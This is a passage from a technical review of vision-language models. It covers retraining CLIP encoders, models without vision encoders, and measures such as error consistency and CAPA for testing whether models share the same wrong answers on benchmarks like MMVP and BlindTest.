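(k₁(uᵢ, uⱼ) − k₂(gᵢ, gⱼ))²

where u stands for CLIP's vectors, g for DINOv2's, and k₁ and k₂ measure similarity. If DINOv2 rates two photographs of dogs as less alike than CLIP does, training pushes CLIP's vectors for them apart. Another term keeps CLIP's vectors close to their original values so that a model built on CLIP can still read them.

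The researchers put the retrained encoder into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and tested the model on MMVP. Changing only the encoder raised accuracy from 23.33% (35 pairs) to 24.67% (37 pairs). After they fine-tuned the language model as well, accuracy reached 34.00% (51 pairs).

They describe this as evidence that CLIP's improved vision carries over to the full model, but two extra pairs are too few to support that. The larger gain came with training of the language model, and that training alone could explain it. Fine-tuning the same language model with the original CLIP would separate the two effects.

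*Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* presents ComCLIP, a method that takes less compute and needs only one pass through its training data. It combines CLIP's original loss with a term that keeps the encoder's vectors near their old values and another that trains CLIP to match DINOv2's measures of similarity between images. Earlier work had found that further training with CLIP's own loss damages the encoder. The ComCLIP researchers attribute the damage largely to the loss's temperature parameter, τ.

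At a temperature of τ = 0.01, a wrong caption that scores 0.10 below the correct one has almost no influence on training. At τ = 0.07, where CLIP's original training started, the wrong caption has about 0.24 times the weight of the correct one, so captions that CLIP already rejects keep changing the encoder. In a test on a smaller CLIP model, training at 0.07 lowered average classification accuracy from 61.82% to 57.90%, while training at 0.01 raised it to 62.90%.

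ComCLIP, mentioned earlier, raised the MMVP-VLM score of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 by about seven pairs. But when the researchers put a ComCLIP encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining anything else, they found no net change across eight benchmarks. They present this as proof of compatibility, which was their aim. It also means that a better encoder score did not produce a better multimodal model.

This result is weaker evidence against the encoder than it looks. All three of ComCLIP's losses apply to the global embedding, which LLaVA's language model never receives. The patch tokens change only to the extent that they contribute to that embedding, and one of the losses discourages changes to it. LLaVA's language model may therefore have received almost the same vectors as before. A small gain on questions about direction or counting also might not show up in a net figure over eight benchmarks.

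The gains in the encoder also need some caution, because KUEA and ComCLIP both use DINOv2 as a teacher, and the MMVP pairs were selected partly with DINOv2.

In the experiments above, training the encoder alone made little difference for most models on Sophon, while a retrained CLIP gave a small gain on charts once the language model had learned to use its vectors. The effect of retraining the encoder seems to depend on the task and on whether the language model adapts to the new encoder.

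### Comparing many encoders under the same language model

Tong and colleagues' experiment encouraged others to use several encoders at once. Li and colleagues list Cambrian-1, which Tong also led, among the models that took this approach in 2024. *EVEv2* (2025) reports that the Cambrian-1 model in the 7-billion-parameter class scored 75.9 on MMBench, a broad test of visual questions, compared with 64.3 for LLaVA-1.5. But Cambrian-1 was fine-tuned on about seven million examples and LLaVA-1.5 on 665,000, so the scores don't show how much the encoders contributed.

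*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* uses the same training for 210 multimodal models, made by combining 70 encoders with three small language models. The researchers kept the encoders frozen. They first trained only the connector, on 558,000 captioned images, and then the connector and the language model together, on 665,000 examples. They ranked the models by their average score over eleven benchmarks covering visual questions, reasoning, reading text, captioning and hallucination.

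Versions of SigLIP 2 fill the top places in the ranking, so the best encoders for this recipe had all learned from captions. The ranking does not rule out blind spots in SigLIP 2, because its eleven benchmarks do not include MMVP.

The study also tested whether measurements of an encoder can predict how well the full model will perform. Linear-probe accuracy predicted this only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.59 for the three language models. The researchers' own measure, RAVEL, reached 0.82 to 0.90. It counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours in the encoder are also nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model.

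Comparing images patch by patch, rather than using one vector per image, raised the average correlation of a simpler version of this measure from 0.19 to 0.55. This fits the evidence from LLaVA that the patch tokens contain much of the useful detail.

The gap between RAVEL and the linear probe suggests that an encoder's usefulness depends heavily on how well its vectors suit the language model, as well as on the information they contain. A model can therefore improve after an encoder swap even if the old encoder's vectors contained the same information. The evidence is only correlational, because the 70 encoders also differ in size, resolution and training data.

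### How models without an encoder take in pixels

Removing the encoder is a less clean test than it looks, because models described as encoder-free work in different ways. Fuyu-8B, an early example, multiplies each patch's pixels by a matrix and places the resulting vectors directly in the language model's input, according to *Breaking the Encoder Barrier for Seamless Video-Language Understanding* (2025). Gemma 4 12B does much the same with larger patches. Inkling-Small, a 2026 model from the American company Thinking Machines, first passes each patch of 40 by 40 pixels through a small four-layer network. That network processes each patch separately, so it cannot compare one patch with another.

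EVE-7B also starts from image patches, but its developers trained its visual features to match those of a pretrained encoder. If that encoder gives two images nearly the same vectors, this part of the training encourages EVE-7B to do so too, which makes it a poor control for a shared blind spot.

Chameleon and Emu3 use a separate network instead of a CLIP-style encoder to convert the image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, much as text is a sequence of words from a vocabulary. This conversion can still lose detail.

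The language model then has to do the encoder's work itself. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) examined how Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small do this. They gave the models 797 photographs, each with no caption, its own caption or captions from other photographs, and measured how much the text changed the internal image vectors. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities.

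In Gemma 4 12B, the score stayed close to 1 through the first 12 of 48 layers and then fell rapidly. In Inkling-Small, the text had almost no effect on the image vectors before layer 10 and a slight effect afterwards. The early layers therefore process an image nearly the same way whatever text accompanies it, as a separate encoder would.

Harwath and colleagues also had each model process the image, sound and text of 1,142 questions separately in the early layers and combine them only later. The models were as accurate as when they processed everything together from the start. An encoder-free model could use the question to select which visual details to keep from the first layer on, but these two models do little of this.

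### The same language model with and without SigLIP 2

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* reports a controlled version of this comparison. The researchers trained two versions of a 323-million-parameter language model from scratch on 40 billion tokens of text and images. One version received patches of 32 by 32 pixels through a single matrix, while the other received the output of a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder. Both versions used the same language model design, data and batch size.

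They then measured how well each version predicted the text that accompanied an image, using the loss L, where lower is better. They computed it with the real image, with the same image cut into patches and shuffled, and with a plain grey image. The difference

L_shuffled − L_real

measures what the model gains from the arrangement of the patches, which the study calls layout information. The unit is the nat, the unit of a natural logarithm. A gain of 0.70 nats means that the correct arrangement roughly doubles the probability of the right next token, taking a geometric average.

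| Image type | Layout information without encoder | Layout information with SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned photographs | 0.229 | 0.733 |
| Charts | 0.475 | 0.828 |
| General visual questions | 0.069 | 0.162 |
| Documents | 0.064 | 0.698 |
| Science and maths figures | 0.025 | 0.176 |
| Screenshots | 0.030 | 0.702 |

With shuffled images, the two versions had almost the same loss on five of the six types. The encoder's advantage therefore came from the arrangement of the image. The encoder also affected the answers. When the model had to read digits from a document, the real image raised accuracy from 62.4% to 89.9% with SigLIP 2. Without the encoder, the real image added only 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points across four model sizes.

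This result goes against a simple version of the blind-spot argument. If caption-trained encoders mainly discarded spatial detail, a model that learned directly from pixels should have used the arrangement of the image better, but it did much worse. However, shuffling the patches breaks up objects and words as well as changing their positions, so the score doesn't separate recognising a dog from recognising which way it faces.

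The researchers also tried to make up for the missing encoder in a smaller model. Showing it about twice as much text from documents didn't help it read them, and neither did using smaller patches. Adding a network with SigLIP 2's design but random starting weights didn't help either, at least within that run's 8 billion tokens. By then, this network had given the model 0.007 nats of layout information on documents, compared with 0.47 for the pretrained SigLIP 2. The benefit therefore came from the encoder's earlier training rather than its design.

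### Larger encoder-free models

With enough training, models can acquire most of this ability without a pretrained encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* applies the same measure to documents, testing 19 public models and model versions. Recent models with an encoder, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, had between 0.65 and 0.82 nats of layout information. Gemma 4 12B, which has no pretrained encoder, had between 0.53 and 0.76, depending on the version and settings. LLaVA-1.5 had only 0.19 despite its CLIP encoder, and its 336-pixel resolution is a likely reason.

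The gap was wider within the Gemma 4 family. When both models received about 260 image vectors, the 26B-A4B, which has an encoder, scored 0.20 nats higher than the 12B. The models also differ in size and design, so the encoder may not account for the whole difference.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* finds that encoder-free models need more computing power to reach the same loss, but improve faster as training is scaled up. It predicts that they will catch up within practical training budgets. However, loss is an imperfect measure of visual ability. In the controlled experiment, the encoder-free model's loss on documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats during training, but the image never accounted for more than 0.11 nats, so most of the improvement came from better prediction of the text.

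Models with and without a vision encoder usually differ in other ways too, which makes their benchmark scores hard to compare. *EVEv2* reports that EVE-7B, which has no encoder, scored 62.6 on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, and that LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has one, scored 62.0. LLaVA-1.5 did better on MMBench, with 64.3 against 52.3, and EVE did better on charts, with 59.1 against 18.2. But EVE's language model received 2,304 image vectors and LLaVA-1.5's received 576, and the two models were trained on different data.

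*Tuna-2* (2026) offers a closer comparison because it describes an encoder-free model alongside a counterpart with an encoder, Tuna-R. According to the summary in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Tuna-R learned faster at first, but the encoder-free model overtook it with more training. Their training differed because Tuna-R needed an extra stage to fit its connector.

Encoder-free models may have an advantage in fine detail. Zhou and colleagues found that these models' image vectors keep pixel-level detail that is much harder to recover from an encoder's output. But that detail only helps if the later layers use it.

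No study appears to have compared matched models with and without an encoder on MMVP or BlindTest. The Gemma 4 family would allow a rough comparison between the 12B, which has no encoder, and the models that have one. If the 12B failed as often as the others, a pretrained encoder could not be the sole cause of such failures, although the 12B might fail for different reasons. If the 12B did better on MMVP, the result would be harder to interpret, because Tong and colleagues chose MMVP's image pairs to confuse CLIP. BlindTest's drawings do not have that bias, so they would be the fairer test.

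## Whether models give the same wrong answers

Many models have low scores on BlindTest, and Tong and colleagues found that several models were weak on the same categories of question as CLIP. Neither result shows that the models fail on the same images. Showing that would require comparing their answers one image at a time.

### How to measure error agreement

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of error agreement that they call error consistency. It starts with the share of items on which two models are either both right or both wrong. Two accurate models will often be right together by chance, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected from unrelated models with the same accuracies:

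κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models have accuracies p and q, their expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than unrelated models would, and a κ of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same items. A negative κ means one model tends to succeed where the other fails.

On the line-crossing task in BlindTest, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 41.6% for GPT-4o and 66.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the two models' errors were unrelated, both would be right on 27.9% of the images and both wrong on 19.3%, for an expected agreement of 47.2%. The paper doesn't report the observed agreement. If it were 70%, for example, κ would be (0.70 − 0.472) / (1 − 0.472), or about 0.43. The table applies this example to the 1,800 images, with one answer per image.

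| Result | Images if errors are unrelated | Images if agreement is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 501 | 707 |
| Only GPT-4o right | 248 | 42 |
| Only Gemini 1.5 Pro right | 704 | 498 |
| Both wrong | 347 | 553 |

A κ of 0.43 would be close to the maximum for these two models. Their accuracies differ by 25.3 percentage points, so they must disagree on at least 25.3% of the images, and κ can't exceed 0.52. Two models with equal accuracies could reach a κ of 1. Comparisons of κ across pairs should therefore use models with similar accuracies, or at least report the maximum κ for each pair.

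Small benchmarks also make κ imprecise. On MMVP's 150 pairs, two unrelated models with the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V would have a κ between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of cases. On 1,800 line drawings, the range for unrelated models with the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro would be about −0.04 to 0.04.

Randomness in the answers also lowers κ. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues ran GPT-4o at its default temperature of 1.0, at which it can answer the same question differently each time, so two runs of GPT-4o would not agree perfectly. Running each model twice would show how much agreement to expect from two identical models.

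### Failing the same question and giving the same wrong answer

κ records only whether each answer is right or wrong. In one BlindTest example, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet both read a circled "l" as "o", while Gemini 1.5 Pro read it as "w". κ treats all three as agreeing, although only two gave the same answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that makes this distinction, called CAPA. It has the same form as κ but counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. When only the final answers are available and each question has k options, the expected agreement is

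pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(k − 1)

The line-crossing task has three possible answers (0, 1 or 2), so two unrelated models that are both wrong would give the same wrong answer half the time. Accounting for this lowers the expected agreement between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 47.2% to 37.5%. In the hypothetical case above, both models are wrong on 553 images, and CAPA depends on how often their wrong answers match on those images.

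| Share of the 553 images with the same wrong answer | κ | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Half | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.03 |

For questions with two options, such as those in MMVP, the two measures are identical because there is only one wrong answer to give.

Even identical wrong answers don't prove that two models have the same fault. A circled letter has at most two neighbours, so two models with unrelated visual problems could easily pick the same neighbour. A mistake in the answer key can also produce matching errors, since every model that answers the question correctly is marked wrong. Li and colleagues corrected some of MMVP's labels, so this could have affected results on that benchmark.

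### The nearest comparison among multimodal models

No published study appears to have directly measured whether multimodal models that share a vision encoder fail on the same images more often than models that don't share one.

The closest comparison is Zhang's *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), which tested whether six open-weight models fail to use the same visual evidence. For each question, software located and blurred the object the question asks about. Zhang then measured how much the blur changed the model's probabilities for the next word. The change should be large if the model uses the object and very small otherwise.

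The six models are LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Idefics3, Qwen3-VL-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Zhang ranked the questions by each model's reaction and calculated the correlation between the rankings for each of the 15 pairs of models. The table separates the four pairs within a model family from the eleven across families.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
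| POPE | Whether an object is in a photograph | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| MMVP | Visible differences between CLIP-blind pairs | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| HallusionBench | Charts, diagrams and visual illusions | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The higher correlations within families can't be attributed to shared encoders. Zhang states that only the two LLaVA models share an encoder, and the other three within-family pairs are all Qwen models. Models in the same family may also have similar training data and language models. The paper gives no separate average for the LLaVA pair, though Zhang has released the figures for every pair.

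The correlations across families are more informative, because those models do not share encoder weights. Zhang suggests that the models ignore the same evidence because their encoders were all trained to match images with captions. But every model also received the same blurred images, which could produce a correlation unrelated to the encoders. If the software blurred the wrong area, or if the rest of the image was enough to answer the question, no model's answer should change.

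Ignoring the blur is also different from making an error. On MMVP, the questions with the weakest reactions had about the same error rate as those with the strongest. Qwen3-VL-8B got 15% of the weakest-reaction questions wrong and 25% of the strongest-reaction questions. The rankings could therefore agree closely on MMVP even if the models failed on different questions.

Zhang found 11 questions on which three models with different encoders (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) were all confidently wrong and were barely affected by the blur. On some of these questions, the models said a clearly visible object wasn't there. These are examples of shared errors without a shared encoder, but 11 questions selected from three benchmarks don't show how common such errors are.

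Zhang also trained linear probes to distinguish the clear images from the blurred ones, using each model's encoder. On 83 images where Qwen3-VL-8B had hardly reacted, the probes were right 72 to 79% of the time, while the six models' most likely next word changed on only 2 to 11% of the images. Zhang interprets this as a readout failure. The probes show that the encoders registered the blur, but detecting blur doesn't require recognising the detail needed to answer the question.

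### What happens when image classifiers share components

Research on image classifiers provides some indirect evidence. Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet-trained networks of different designs on silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures in which one object had the texture of another. In all three experiments, the networks' errors agreed more closely with one another than people's errors did. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the altered textures. Networks can evidently develop similar errors from the same training images without sharing weights.

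In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether shared components cause shared failures. They were concerned with people whom every automated system rejects, such as job applicants screened by similar software at every company. Their measure H divides the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. For the hypothetical line-crossing result, with 553 joint failures instead of the expected 347, H would be about 1.6.

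In one set of experiments, researchers trained simple models to make predictions from credit and census records. Some models were trained on the same records and others on separate records from the same source. Sharing records generally, but not always, raised H. Error rates were nearly the same either way, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in H.

Their experiment with CLIP gave a less expected result. They trained one classifier to detect earrings in photographs of celebrities and another to detect necklaces. In one version, both classifiers used a frozen CLIP encoder. In a second, both started from CLIP's weights and continued training. In a third, both used the same network design but started from random weights.

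The classifiers trained from random weights had the most shared failures relative to the number expected from their error rates. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these classifiers learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's broader training made the other classifiers less likely to. Among the classifiers that used CLIP, those with a frozen encoder had more shared failures than those with a fine-tuned one, as one would expect if sharing weights makes models fail on the same photographs.

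This supports the idea that models with an unchanged CLIP encoder should share more errors than models whose developers trained it further. It also shows that replacing a shared encoder with separately trained ones does not necessarily make errors more varied if those encoders learn from the same data. However, the classifiers had no language model, and each pair worked on two different questions about the same faces, so the result may not carry over to multimodal models that answer the same question.

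### Agreement between text models

Text models do not receive images, so their errors show how much agreement can arise without a vision encoder. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often they gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong.

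| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The comparison with random choice overstates how unusual this agreement is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even unrelated models may choose the same one. The differences between pairs of models are easier to interpret. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. Pairs with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time, so most of the agreement above chance did not depend on shared architecture or company.

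Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. One possible reason is that accurate models make few errors on ordinary questions, so a larger share of their remaining errors comes from ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key.

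On HELM, a Llama 3.2 model that accepts images and a text-only Llama 3.1 model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the language model that the two share. Two multimodal models with different encoders could therefore give the same wrong answers because they share a language model. A study that compares models with a shared encoder has to check that they don't also share a language model.

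Recent models from competing developers can also agree closely. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on classifying 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each failed 35 passages, and both failed 27 of the 43 passages that at least one of them failed. If their failures were independent, they would share only two or three. The κ for this pair is about 0.75. The two leading Qwen models, which come from the same developer, shared 60 of 94 failures, for a κ of about 0.74.

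In this example, a common developer made no visible difference to error agreement. *FinGREAT* does not identify the cause of the agreement, but mentions training data, model behaviour and ambiguous passages as possibilities. The results show that a high κ between two multimodal models would be weak evidence of a shared encoder unless it were higher than the κ between similar models with different encoders.

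### Expectations learned from data

Models trained on similar data may also develop the same expectations about what images usually contain, which can lead them to give the same wrong answer even when their encoders are entirely different.

Gemini 1.5 Pro tends to answer "5" when counting BlindTest's overlapping circles, possibly because the circles are laid out like the Olympic rings. It scored 20.25%, close to the 20% it would get by answering "5" every time, since each number of circles from five to nine appears equally often.

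Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on these circles, and five of them (InternVL-2 and four versions of LLaVA-OneVision) scored exactly 20.00%. The simplest explanation is that each of the five gave a single answer to every image, though the researchers do not say so. If all five always answered "5", any two of them would have a κ of 1. If one always answered "5" and another always answered "6", their κ would be −0.25. In both cases, κ would reflect the models' default answers and not what their encoders had recorded.

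The Olympic rings would explain why these models had a default answer for circles. The same five models scored between 7% and 14% on overlapping pentagons, so they did not also give one answer between 5 and 9 to all of those images. But Gemini scored only 24.2% on pentagons, which form no equally famous logo, so its difficulty with overlapping shapes must have some other cause too.

Gazak and colleagues found that models gave default answers to questions about dot patterns that don't resemble any familiar object. GPT-4o answered "45°" to 98% of the questions about the size of a rotation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B always answered "counterclockwise" when asked about the direction of a rotation. Any other model that always answered "counterclockwise" would make the same errors on the clockwise rotations, whatever encoder it had.

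### Familiar images with one detail changed

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested such expectations in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They changed a detail in familiar images, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count. The benchmark's 1,392 images also include flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. People checked the images and rejected those that were poor or debatable.

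The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered images, all five models identified every subject and answered every counting question correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and the best model, o4-mini, scored 20.25%. Accuracy was 1.01% for birds with an extra leg, 2.50% for mammals with an extra leg and 0.44% for altered car logos. All five models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

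The models gave the answer that fits the familiar version 75.70% of the time. Vo and colleagues define this figure as a share of all answers, although Gazak and colleagues cite it as a share of the errors. Since 82.95% of answers were wrong, the familiar answer accounts for about 91% of the errors, provided both averages cover the same questions.

These numbers also illustrate how κ can be low even when two models share an error. Suppose two models each give the familiar answer on a random 75.7% of the images and the correct answer on a random 17.05%, independently of each other. Their κ is 0 because they fail on the same images only as often as chance predicts. But both are wrong on 68.8% of the images, and on 83% of those they give the same wrong answer. Comparing the answers themselves, as CAPA does, would reveal this overlap.

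Several controls suggest that the familiar subject matters. The researchers asked each counting question in two neutral wordings and at three image sizes, and size had little effect. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 percentage points. Without a car around it, an altered logo may be less likely to prompt an answer based on the real one. But removing the background could also make the altered detail easier to detect, which may explain part of the gain.

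Vo and colleagues also added the subject's name to the altered images, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes. Accuracy fell by another two to six points, which they attribute to associations learned from text. The name doesn't indicate how many stripes the image has, so the drop is hard to explain as a failure to see them. But the name was part of the image and passed through any encoder the model had, so the experiment doesn't show whether the association lies in the encoder or the language model.

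Such expectations can come from the image itself as well as from world knowledge. The researchers invented patterned grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours, and models often answered as if that cell followed the pattern. The models could not have memorised these grids, so the expectation must have come from the rest of the image.

The study does not rule out an encoder failure either. If an encoder produced nearly the same vectors for four legs and five, the language model would have to rely on the usual number of legs and answer "four". It would still be right about the unaltered dogs. Because these models are closed, outside researchers can't probe their encoders to see whether the vectors represent the fifth leg.

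### An experiment that would separate the causes

To tell whether models give the same wrong answer because they share an encoder or because they share expectations, researchers would need models that combine several encoders with several language models and are otherwise trained the same way. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes such a set, with 70 encoders and three language models. Among its 210 models, there are 210 pairs in which the two models share only an encoder, 7,245 in which they share only a language model and 14,490 in which they share neither.

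Running all the models on BlindTest would show how error agreement differs across the three groups. If a shared encoder causes models to fail on the same images, pairs that share only an encoder should agree more than equally accurate pairs that share neither an encoder nor a language model. If the agreement comes mainly from the language model's priors, it should be highest among pairs that share a language model. All 210 models learned from the same images and questions, so even pairs with neither part in common may agree well above chance, which makes the difference between groups more useful than the level of agreement in any one group.

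The test should also include familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same visual problem, such as a dog with five legs and an invented object with five similar supports. Models that rely on what they expect of dogs should answer "four" for the dog but not for the object. If the encoder can't register the fifth leg or support, the models should get both wrong, although their wrong answers for the object may vary more because an invented object has no usual number of supports.

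Linear probes could then test whether each frozen encoder distinguishes four legs from five. If a probe reliably tells them apart and the model still answers "four", the model's prior is the more likely cause. A failed probe would not by itself show that the encoder is the cause.
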